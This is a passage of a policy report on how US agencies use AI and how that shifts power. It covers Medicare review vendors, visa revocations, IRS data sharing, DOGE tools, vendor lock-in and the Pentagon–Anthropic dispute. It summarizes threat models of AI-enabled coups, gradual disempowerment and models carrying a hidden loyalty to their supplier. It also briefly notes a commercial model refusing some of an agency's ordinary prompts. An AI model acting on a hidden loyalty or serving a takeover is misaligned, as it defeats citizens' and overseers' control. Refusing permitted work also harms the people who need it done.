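The vendors have applied the same national program very differently. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Virtix, the Washington vendor, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. The two states may have had different mixes of requests, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions".

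Other failures were ordinary delays. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February, and one request in the program went unanswered for 83 days. Hospitals in Washington reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that they had previously completed in about two weeks. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of the delays to an unfinished portal and billing mismatches rather than AI, but whatever the cause, patients can't contest a decision they haven't received.

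It is unclear how much the AI decides. In Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an engineer who asked not to be named says that the tools resemble older text-analysis software and that CMS employees make the final decisions. That conflicts with the official description, in which the vendors decide. If the engineer is right, the government has kept more control than GAO thought, and the public knows even less about who is responsible for a refusal.

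### Visa revocations

The State Department's use of AI relates more directly to the worry about political control, because the department was partly examining what people had said. In March 2025 Axios reported that the department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, or other US-designated terrorist organizations. Officials called the effort "Catch and Revoke" and argued that a visa is a privilege and that immigration law lets the government exclude people who endorse terrorism.

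Secretary of State Marco Rubio said later that month that he had revoked perhaps 300 visas. By August 2025, the State Department had reported revoking more than 6,000 student visas. It attributed 200 to 300 to support for terrorism, and most of the others to overstays or crimes such as assault and drunk driving. These totals don't show how many cases began with an AI flag.

A Homeland Security official described a more manual process when testifying in a lawsuit brought by university professors. The official said analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people, many of them taken from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. The analysts wrote reports on some of these people for the State Department. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian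 speech.

One revoked visa belonged to Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had co-written an opinion article criticizing Tufts University's response to calls to divest from Israel. The Washington Post reported that a State Department memo had found no evidence linking her to antisemitic activity or support for a terrorist organization. The department revoked her visa anyway, under a broader power to revoke visas at its discretion. Better software would not have prevented this, because officials knew what the evidence lacked, so the case is good evidence of selective enforcement but only weak evidence about AI.

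### Selective use without errors

A system can be accurate and still give officials a way to punish opponents. Suppose software checks the tax records of 10,000 donors to the governing party and 10,000 donors to the opposition, and correctly identifies 200 offenders in each group. Officials then pursue 100 of the opposition donors and five of the governing party's. All 105 are guilty, and the evidence against each is sound. A test of the software's accuracy would not reveal the bias, which is visible only to someone who can also examine the 295 cases that officials dropped.

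Officials could get the same result at an earlier stage. They might search only for people on a list of critics. In the visa cases, many of the names similarly came from a list of activists. Or they might set a lower audit threshold in regions that voted against them and say they are responding to local fraud.

Officials could also use exemptions to favor their allies. CMS planned a "gold card" that would let doctors with a good record of compliance skip WISeR's reviews. This is a sensible way to save time if a published test determines who qualifies. But if officials could choose the recipients privately, they could spare their friends the reviews without improperly refusing any opponent. There is no evidence that anyone has used WISeR this way. Four of its six states voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and two voted for Kamala Harris, which is not what we would expect from a program designed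 to punish opponents.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) describes a more powerful hypothetical AI system. It combines information that agencies already hold lawfully, such as mortgage applications, with purchased data and footage from public cameras. It then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information, and decides whether to recommend prosecution. O'Keefe expects it would find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. Without technical safeguards, a malicious government could use it to systematically scrutinize its opponents and ignore its allies.

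Prosecutors have always had to choose among cases, and lack of time has usually limited how many people they could investigate. Software that searches records quickly weakens that limit. An official could start with a person instead of a crime and be fairly confident of finding something, since many people have made a mistake on a form.

The courts offer little protection at this stage. O'Keefe notes that defendants rarely succeed in arguing that a prosecution was selective or vindictive. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who claims racial bias must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people of another race before the court will order the prosecutors to open their relevant files, which is hard when the evidence is in those files. A jury can still acquit someone who is innocent, but in O'Keefe's example the people charged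 may well be guilty.

O'Keefe wants Congress to approve such systems in advance. The danger arises only if officials are willing to abuse the system and prosecutors go along with them.

### When automation makes treatment fairer

Human caseworkers can be arbitrary too. One may be harsher than another, and a prejudiced official may leave no record of the real reason for refusing someone. Software can apply the same test to everyone and record each step. Henderson and Scrimgeour quote the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, as saying that public-sector AI can "strengthen the accountability of governments".

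MiDAS gives this argument some support. Because the system left records of its fraud findings, the state could review more than 22,000 of them. Reconstructing as many private judgments by caseworkers would have been much harder. But uniform treatment is good only if the rule is sound, and Robodebt applied the same unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people.

The records help only if an independent auditor can read them. To detect political selection, the auditor would need to know who changed a threshold and when, which lists the agency searched, and whom it flagged but did not pursue. If the log covered only the people the agency punished, the donor prosecutions would look regular.

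EFF had to sue to get about 1,000 pages of WISeR contracts, status reports and complaints, and important questions about the vendors' AI remain unanswered. House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot and asked for refusal rates, the reasons for refusals and the results of appeals. With that data for each vendor, Congress could check whether patients with similar needs get the same answer in Ohio as in Washington.

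## What check is lost when AI does the work of civil servants?

An official who receives an improper order can refuse it, carry it out slowly, leak it, or resign and explain why. Anyone who wants to misuse an agency therefore needs many people to cooperate. When software does the work, the person giving the order may need only a few others who can change the settings.

An order that needs fewer officials could be much less likely to meet a refusal. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. With only two officials, it is about 10 percent. Real officials' decisions are not independent, since one refusal may encourage others and one dismissal may frighten them. A leader can also replace whoever refuses and try again, in which case the refusal only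 delays the order. Leaks are harder to undo. Charles Borges's account of the Social Security data in the cloud, for example, stayed public after he resigned.

### Four versions of the argument

Schneier and Sanders made the argument in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), three weeks into Trump's second term. They observe that a president's orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. The size and continuity of the civil service "act as ballast that resists institutional change." If AI replaced most of these people, a president could redirect a welfare program toward a favored group by editing one prompt. Schneier and Sanders don't say how capable the AI would have to be. Their examples are mostly routine casework, some of which Robodebt and MiDAS had already automated with simple rules.

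Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a more extreme case. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which gives those people some power. Sufficiently advanced AI could let a leader replace all of them, and then the leader's closest allies, with systems loyal to the leader alone. This would take AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and public administration. In April 2025 the authors thought such AI was far beyond existing systems but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

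They don't expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, because people will scrutinize the systems that governments use. But in one of their scenarios, a popular president demands AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and the president goes ahead anyway.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone seeking more power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could have a similar effect, because each improvement gives governments another reason to employ fewer people. This can start without a sudden leap in capability,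 but it is complete only when machines outcompete people at almost everything. By then politicians might also have lost control, because they would depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. That outcome would differ from capture by a small group.

O'Keefe comes closest to describing incremental capture. O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants have strong reasons to resist abuses, because they have their own values, a duty to obey the law, and fewer legal protections than the president. An AI system built only to obey would have no career or reputation to protect and no fear of prison. O'Keefe accepts that human officials are sometimes wicked, but one official can do only limited damage, while one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. O'Keefe is less worried about narrow AI tools, which seem unlikely to displace enough civil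 servants to be destabilizing.

Each version assumes that human officials do in fact obstruct improper orders. The disputes over government data in 2025 provide a test.

### Refusals at Treasury and Social Security

David Lebryk, the senior Treasury official responsible for most federal payments, left in January 2025 after resisting DOGE's attempts to get into the payment system, according to Michigan Public (2025). According to CBPP's *"DOGE" Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*, reports of resistance by senior civil servants began to emerge on January 31. The payments bureau started giving a DOGE employee access that same day. Trump had been in office for 11 days, so the resistance delayed access by less than two weeks. The publicity may have achieved more than the delay, because a judge restricted the access in February.

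Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, left in mid-February after more than 30 years at the agency. Two people familiar with her departure told AP (2025) that she left after refusing to give DOGE staff sensitive information. An administration official gave a slightly different account in CBS News' *Social Security Administration acting commissioner steps down*, saying that King resigned after Leland Dudek replaced her. Within a month, the agency was defending the DOGE team's access in court.

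Neither refusal held after the official who made it left. At Social Security, the White House did not need to bring in an outsider, because Dudek already worked there, overseeing an office that investigated fraud.

### Refusals at the tax agency

The IRS resisted for longer. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, wanted taxpayers' addresses, but the tax code allows the IRS to disclose them only under strict conditions. An official who discloses them illegally can go to prison for up to five years.

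- On February 18, 2025, ICE asked for information on about 700,000 people with final deportation orders. Within days Douglas O'Donnell, then acting commissioner, replied that the IRS could not provide it, according to court records described in Bloomberg Government's *ICE Sought Records on 1.3 Million Taxpayers, Filing Shows* (2025). WHDH reports that O'Donnell also refused to sign a data-sharing agreement, and retired shortly afterward.
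- In March the IRS removed its acting chief counsel, William Paul, and gave the job to Andrew De Mello, a lawyer from the same office, as Hussein reported. Paul had learned that Elon Musk's allies considered him uncooperative, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Head, Privacy Chief to Quit After Immigration Data Deal*.
- In April the agencies signed an agreement. Melanie Krause, the next acting commissioner, and the agency's privacy chief then decided to leave.
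- In June ICE asked for records on 7.6 million people. De Mello refused because the request didn't meet the agreement's own conditions, which included written assurance that each person was under criminal investigation. He lost his job two days later, on June 27, according to the investigative news outlet ProPublica.
- The court records date a narrower request, for 1.28 million people, to that same day. In August the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses.

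ICE took about six months to get any addresses, and its final request was about one-sixth the size of the one De Mello rejected. Only 3.7 percent of the entries in the smaller request produced a match. At the same rate, the larger one would have yielded about 280,000 addresses, although the rate could easily have been different. The refusals therefore seem to have protected many people, at least for a while.

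De Mello's refusal is especially good evidence for the argument because it shows that a leader who selects officials for loyalty can still misjudge how far they will go. According to ProPublica, administration officials had thought he would be more willing than Paul to carry out the president's agenda, but he also refused when the request went beyond what he thought the law allowed.

The IRS case also shows how automation can make such refusals matter less. Law enforcement agencies used to request records on a few people at a time, rarely more than a dozen, and explain why each was relevant to a criminal inquiry. The IRS answers about 30,000 requests in a typical year, so ICE's final request equaled more than 42 years of normal work. Officials couldn't have examined every name by hand in a few weeks. The IRS used a computer script to match the names with its records, according to a declaration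 described by FedScoop.

Under its blueprint, which ProPublica obtained, the system would have rejected requests with missing information. For example, ICE had to name the criminal law it was using to investigate each person. But the software could confirm only that ICE had filled in the field, not that there was a real investigation, so it codified the requirement without the legal judgment. De Mello had questioned whether the request met that condition, and a former senior IRS official called the idea that ICE had seven million criminal investigations "a fantasy." In practice, the IRS even accepted ZIP codes that weren't real.

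Some IRS engineers and lawyers avoided the project because they feared prosecution, but others built the system without them. Once it existed, officials would no longer have to approve each disclosure. An engineer told ProPublica that changing one parameter could make the system return a person's employer and family relationships as well as their address.

The tax agency's inspector general later found, in a June 2026 report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026), that the matching criteria "were unable to identify and match the records accurately and consistently". ICE had also failed to meet data-security standards before it signed the agreement. In September, when the appeals court upheld the block on sharing, Judge Cornelia Pillard criticized a procedure that "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", Raymond reported.

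The script was ordinary software, so we can't infer from the case how an advanced AI system would have behaved. A capable language model might well have flagged 7.6 million criminal investigations as implausible if someone had asked it to check.

Officials who withhold information also can't stop the government from getting it elsewhere. In June 2026, while the court's block was in force, ICE signed a contract with a private supplier for the type of taxpayer identification number that the IRS issues to people without Social Security numbers. ICE said the numbers were for fraud investigations.

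### Job cuts and AI tools

Fortune (2026) reports that 386,826 people left the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, only about 17,000 of them through formal layoffs. Thousands of those who left were probationary employees. The figure doesn't measure jobs lost to AI. It also isn't a net loss, because agencies were still hiring, and by March 2026 they were recruiting young graduates.

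The administration did plan to automate some government work. The General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, and has a technology branch that serves other agencies. In February 2025 the branch's new head, former Tesla engineer Thomas Shedd, told staff that GSA was pursuing an "AI-first strategy", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff 'AI-First' Is the Future*. He wanted to centralize data from across the government, automate much of its financial work, and offer AI coding agents to every agency.

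Staff also used the meeting to raise legal concerns about proposed changes to Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. Shedd then said the government should "try to get consent" but "should still push forward", according to a recording obtained by 404 Media. Coding agents could have made the changes without raising those concerns, unless someone had told them to check the law.

The first tools were modest. Fortune (2025) reported that GSA gave a chatbot called GSAi to about 1,500 workers in March, after a pilot with 150, and that an internal memo suggested using it for tasks such as drafting emails. Work on it had started months earlier, but DOGE sped up its release. WIRED's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* quoted one employee who called it "about as good as an intern." Meanwhile, Shedd had fired around 90 technologists and announced that the branch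 would shrink by half. GSA was losing people who could have built and tested its AI tools, well before those tools could replace them.

Anthony Jancso, a startup founder and former early recruiter for DOGE, made a much larger claim. Haskins and Elliott report in *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* that he was hiring technologists to deploy AI agents across the government. Jancso said the project had identified more than 300 standardized roles, and that automating them could free at least 70,000 full-time employees for other work within a year. He posted this in an online group for former employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company, and some of them responded with clown emojis. The post was a recruitment pitch, so it is evidence of what the project hoped to do, not that agents had taken over any jobs.

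*AI in Government* (Schneier on Security), another essay by Schneier and Sanders, reported few successful examples of automation and little savings by September 2025. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) was more upbeat in December, describing the agency's work on AI as "full speed ahead". Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the failures of the first tools are a poor guide to what agencies could automate now.

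*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) examined federal staffing from 2019 to 2024. As agencies shifted toward occupations whose tasks AI could in principle perform or assist with, their share of routine jobs fell and their share of expert jobs grew, which looks different from mass replacement. The study measures how much of the work AI could affect, not whether agencies used it, so it can't show that AI caused the change. If the pattern continues, agencies might lose clerks but keep the lawyers and specialists who are best placed to recognize an illegal order.

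A rule unrelated to AI may make those specialists easier to fire. The Office of Personnel Management issued it in February 2026, creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career officials who influence policy. The office estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 positions. People in these positions lose the usual right to appeal a dismissal to an independent board. The rule forbids political loyalty tests, and its supporters argue managers need a practical way to remove people who perform badly or obstruct policy. The removals at the IRS happened without the rule, which suggests it would matter most for officials below the top posts.

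### AI for contracts and regulations

DOGE also used AI to recommend government cuts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer built a tool to label contracts "munchable" if the department could do without them. The journalists Brandon Roberts, Vernal Coleman and Eric Umansky obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool examined only the opening part of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. It marked over 2,000 contracts as munchable, but the journalists couldn't establish how many the department canceled as a result. The engineer said he wouldn't recommend that anyone run the code and simply follow its output.

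Another tool was supposed to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool sometimes misread the law and wrongly concluded that a regulation went beyond it. Schneier and Sanders point out that clearing out obsolete rules can be useful and nonpartisan, as it was in Ireland, where people did the work. But they object that DOGE and the backers of similar projects in Ohio, Virginia and Congress have openly ideological aims, so the AI would serve a partisan agenda instead of analyzing the rules objectively.

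Agencies may also use AI to write rules. In January 2026 the journalist Jesse Coburn reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the department didn't need perfect rules: "We want good enough." Staff would still review the drafts, but how much of a check that provides depends on whether they have the time and expertise to find errors and omissions.

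### Who controls the draft?

Officials can keep their jobs and formal authority but lose influence over decisions if AI selects what they read and writes what they sign. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) calls the underlying problem a "verification gap". Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it, so the power to decide can move to whoever controls the information and the wording.

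Niu draws the idea from imperial China. After a major rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to get military orders past a slow bureaucracy. The eunuchs began as messengers, then gained the authority to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and eventually became more powerful than the chancellor, although the emperor still made the final decisions. In a modern agency, the people who configure the software that searches files, ranks documents and drafts recommendations might hold similar power. A small group could control these settings across many offices, and officials might not realize that anything was missing from their briefings.

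The paper also tests whether failures become less visible as governments become more digital. It compares a United Nations index of online public services with a public database of AI incidents, using 80 annual observations from ten democracies between 2016 and 2024. In the main model, a rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, is associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in a country's chance of having any recorded incident the following year. That result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A second model meets the standard but relies on only six countries. Where incidents were recorded, the paper finds no clear link between digital services and the incident rate.

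Niu acknowledges that these data can't distinguish safer governments from those that are merely quieter. The index also measures online services rather than the use of AI in drafting, and the incidents aren't limited to government systems. Because the UN publishes the index only every two years, the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. The statistics are therefore a very weak test of the mechanism, though the history makes it plausible.

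### Should unelected officials be able to refuse?

Career officials are unelected and keep their jobs when governments change. If they can block any policy they dislike, voters have less control over the government. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could, in theory, help new leaders carry out their voters' wishes faster. Musk saw Treasury staff as the problem and said they were criminally enabling fraudulent payments.

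This is a good objection to officials who stall lawful policies, but it is less convincing when they refuse to break a statute, because elected legislators wrote the statute. The government told the appeals court that blocking the IRS from sharing addresses hindered law enforcement. "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court," Pillard replied. The law was less clear when De Mello refused, because a judge had upheld the agreement with ICE the previous month, but De Mello was trying to enforce its conditions. The refusals at Treasury are harder to assess because judges disagreed about whether DOGE's access was lawful.

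Civil servants also carry out abuses. Australian officials ran Robodebt for more than three years, and during the Second World War the US Census Bureau gave the Army population data that helped it round up Japanese Americans. Most officials obey most orders, and an agency usually couldn't function otherwise. The check that automation would remove is therefore unreliable, but the IRS case suggests that it can still limit the damage.

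### Could software refuse instead?

AI systems don't have to obey every order. Developers already train their models to refuse some requests, and a government could require its systems to refuse unlawful ones. Fear of dismissal wouldn't sway such a system, and it could apply the same legal test to every request. O'Keefe has argued for building government AI this way, but warns that the law always has gaps, which clever systems will be good at finding. The proposal also depends on the supplier not having given the system a hidden loyalty to someone else.

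Software could also keep better records than people do. Treasury's logs couldn't show what a DOGE adviser had viewed on staff members' screens. If the adviser had asked an AI assistant instead, it could have recorded each request and who made it. Someone outside the agency's leadership would still need access to the log.

Whoever controls an AI system can usually change its instructions. ICE's request took more than four months to get past O'Donnell, Paul and De Mello, and each departure left evidence that journalists and courts could follow. A refusal built into software would offer similar protection only if removing it were just as slow and visible.

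## How does reliance on one vendor shift power?

Governments buy most of their AI from private companies, which decide what it can do and sometimes set conditions on its use. An agency that can easily change suppliers can reject conditions it dislikes, but vendor lock-in makes that harder.

### How lock-in forms

Lock-in often starts with a free or discounted offer. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that, after a serious breach of government networks, Microsoft had offered federal agencies free security upgrades and consultants to install them. Former salespeople said the company expected agencies to keep paying once the free period ended, because the products would be so hard to remove. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent government request for better security.

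The longer an agency uses a system, the more data it stores in the supplier's structure. It can usually export the basic tables, but the links between records, the access permissions and the reports staff have built may not work in a rival product. Staff also learn one set of tools and write their procedures around it. If the agency loses its own engineers, as the General Services Administration did when it cut its technology branch, it may need the supplier's help even to work out whether it could switch to another one.

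The supplier also has an advantage when the agency wants something new. Federal rules let agencies skip competition in some cases where hiring a different company would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate costs. The supplier can often qualify for this exception because it built the first system.

Switching costs let a supplier charge more than its rivals. Suppose a rival offers an equally good product for $7 million a year, but moving to it would cost an agency a one-time $20 million. Over a five-year contract, the rival would cost the agency $55 million, so the current supplier could charge almost $11 million a year and still be less expensive. If moving cost only $5 million, the limit would be $8 million a year.

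### Why an agency might want one supplier

Agencies have practical reasons to rely on one vendor. A large customer can negotiate discounts, and products from one company usually work together without custom software to connect them. Security approval for each vendor can also take a long time. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, needed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency that wants three suppliers for secret work may have to wait for three such reviews.

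These savings are real, and a careful official might reasonably choose a single supplier. But the choice can also shift power in three directions.

The vendor gains leverage over the government. It can raise prices, drop a feature or refuse a use, and an agency that can't switch vendors has to accept the change or go without the software. The vendor can also affect an agency's work by accident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency needed Anthropic and its partners to change what the software would do. They did so when they learned of the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

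The executive branch may gain more power than the vendor. If many agencies use one system, a president's appointees can use one contract or one group of administrators to change how all of those agencies work. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. Neutrality is a sensible requirement, but the executive branch judges whether a model meets it, and a vendor that disagrees could lose its federal customers.

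Relying on a vendor also makes it harder for people outside the executive to see how the government makes decisions. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so an agency can withhold details about a vendor's software that it might have had to release about its own. EFF's lawsuit over Medicare's AI pilot shows how hard it can be to get even the contracts. The vendor itself may not know how its software is being used; Anthropic, for example, can't see the prompts that the military sends to Claude.

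### Palantir

Palantir has an unusually broad presence in the federal government. Its Foundry software connects an agency's existing databases and represents their contents as linked objects, such as people, vehicles and payments. Staff build applications on these objects. An agency that stopped using Foundry could take its data tables with it but would have to rebuild the applications.

In the summer of 2025, the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that combined 75 overlapping contracts, 15 held directly by Palantir and 60 related ones. The agreement runs for up to ten years and has a ceiling of $10 billion, though the Army can spend much less. The Army said it would bring volume discounts and remove resellers' fees. Combining contracts this way is a standard efficiency measure, but it also makes Palantir the easiest choice whenever part of the Army needs new data software.

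Palantir's work for ICE is a clearer example of lock-in. ICE had used the company's case-management software for about a decade when it added roughly $30 million to an existing contract in April 2025 for a platform called ImmigrationOS. The platform was meant to help ICE choose whom to deport, track people who left on their own, and manage cases through to removal. ICE justified skipping competition by arguing that only Palantir could deliver a prototype in time, partly because the company already knew the agency's operations.

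Civilian agencies also use Palantir's software. Tax investigators have used it since 2018, and health agencies have used it to track disease. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that at least four federal agencies had adopted Palantir's Foundry, and linked its spread to Trump's order on information silos. Democrats in Congress asked whether the company was helping to build a single database on Americans.

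Palantir denied this, saying that its customers own and control their data, that it processes the data only on their instructions, and that its software restricts and logs what each user can see. This is a good answer to the fear that Palantir will exploit the records for itself, but it doesn't address the cost of switching to another vendor. It also doesn't address the fear that the executive will misuse linked records, because the executive is the customer that controls them.

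These contracts show that Palantir has become difficult to avoid in several parts of the government, but none shows that it has dictated a policy to an agency.

### The low-price AI deals

GSA's deals with AI companies suggest that it is not relying on a single supplier. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT for $1 per federal agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government at the same price. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and in September Elon Musk's xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. GSA also opened USAi, a site where agencies could try models from several companies.

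These prices are far below the cost of serving a large agency, so the companies presumably hoped to gain something else, such as paying customers later. The Microsoft offer was similar, but an agency with four nearly free chatbots can compare them, and moving a drafting task from one to another may take little more than retesting the same instructions. The deals will have limited lock-in only if agencies still have a choice when they renew at full price. An agency could also buy models from four companies but run them all inside one company's data platform, which would then be harder to replace than the models.

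### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using in classified systems and in a war. US intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024. It was the first frontier model on classified government networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

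Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude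 is dangerous to use, while forcing Anthropic to supply it implies that Claude is essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

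Civilian agencies obeyed the president's social media post within days. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi the same day the post appeared, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. By March 3 the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs had taken similar steps. Many of these agencies had no part in the dispute. Their response is good evidence that the executive can remove a supplier from much of the government almost at once, but weaker evidence that it could use a shared supplier to steer decisions, which would require changing what the software does.

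### Who could do without whom?

The military took longer. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department gave its units 180 days to remove the products, but they had not finished when that deadline passed around the start of September.

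On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, estimated that about 90 percent of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him admitting that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

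Replacing Claude took about seven months. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in presenting the change as painless, because Claude had been running inside Palantir's military platform, the Maven Smart System. Michael also claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. No independent comparison of the work before and after the switch seems to be public.

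The government had more leverage than the vendor. Anthropic couldn't make the department accept its terms, and it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But the department depended on Anthropic's product enough to keep using it for more than half a year after labeling it a security risk, during a war. The department also kept negotiating. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here."

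The department replaced the language model inside Maven but kept Maven itself. Language models are easier to replace than a platform that connects an army's data, because several companies make capable ones and they respond to ordinary written instructions. A dispute with Palantir could well take much longer to resolve.

The availability of other models also weakened Anthropic's restrictions as a check on the government. The same competition that protects an agency from overcharging helps it get around a vendor's objections. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military's classified networks.

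Competition between suppliers didn't remove the objections entirely. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and later amended its agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Scientific American attributed the added surveillance limits to pressure on Altman from inside the company and from the public. A government can't avoid a limit by changing supplier if enough suppliers insist on it.

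### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each designation rested on a different law. District Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on March 26. Her ruling, reposted online as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, describes the case as part of "an important public debate" about who sets the limits on military AI.

The D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over the other designation, refused on April 8 to suspend it, so it stayed in force even though a court had blocked the first. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with military supplies during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

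On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the department remained free to choose another vendor.

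Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this doesn't require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. He also thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

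The two courts agree on more than the outcomes suggest. Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, but it decides how the next one will behave. The same is true of every company that trains a model for the government, which is why Judge Karen Henderson's dissent is important. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In her view, the law doesn't apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

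Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request, arguing that future administrations could use the ruling to punish any company that falls out of favor. In November, the petition was still pending and the label remained in effect. That month, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

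### Should a vendor be able to limit lawful uses?

The first objection to such limits is that companies are less accountable to the public than the government is. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. People who dislike the administration can share this objection, because a company with different politics could just as easily forbid a future government to use its models to enforce environmental law.

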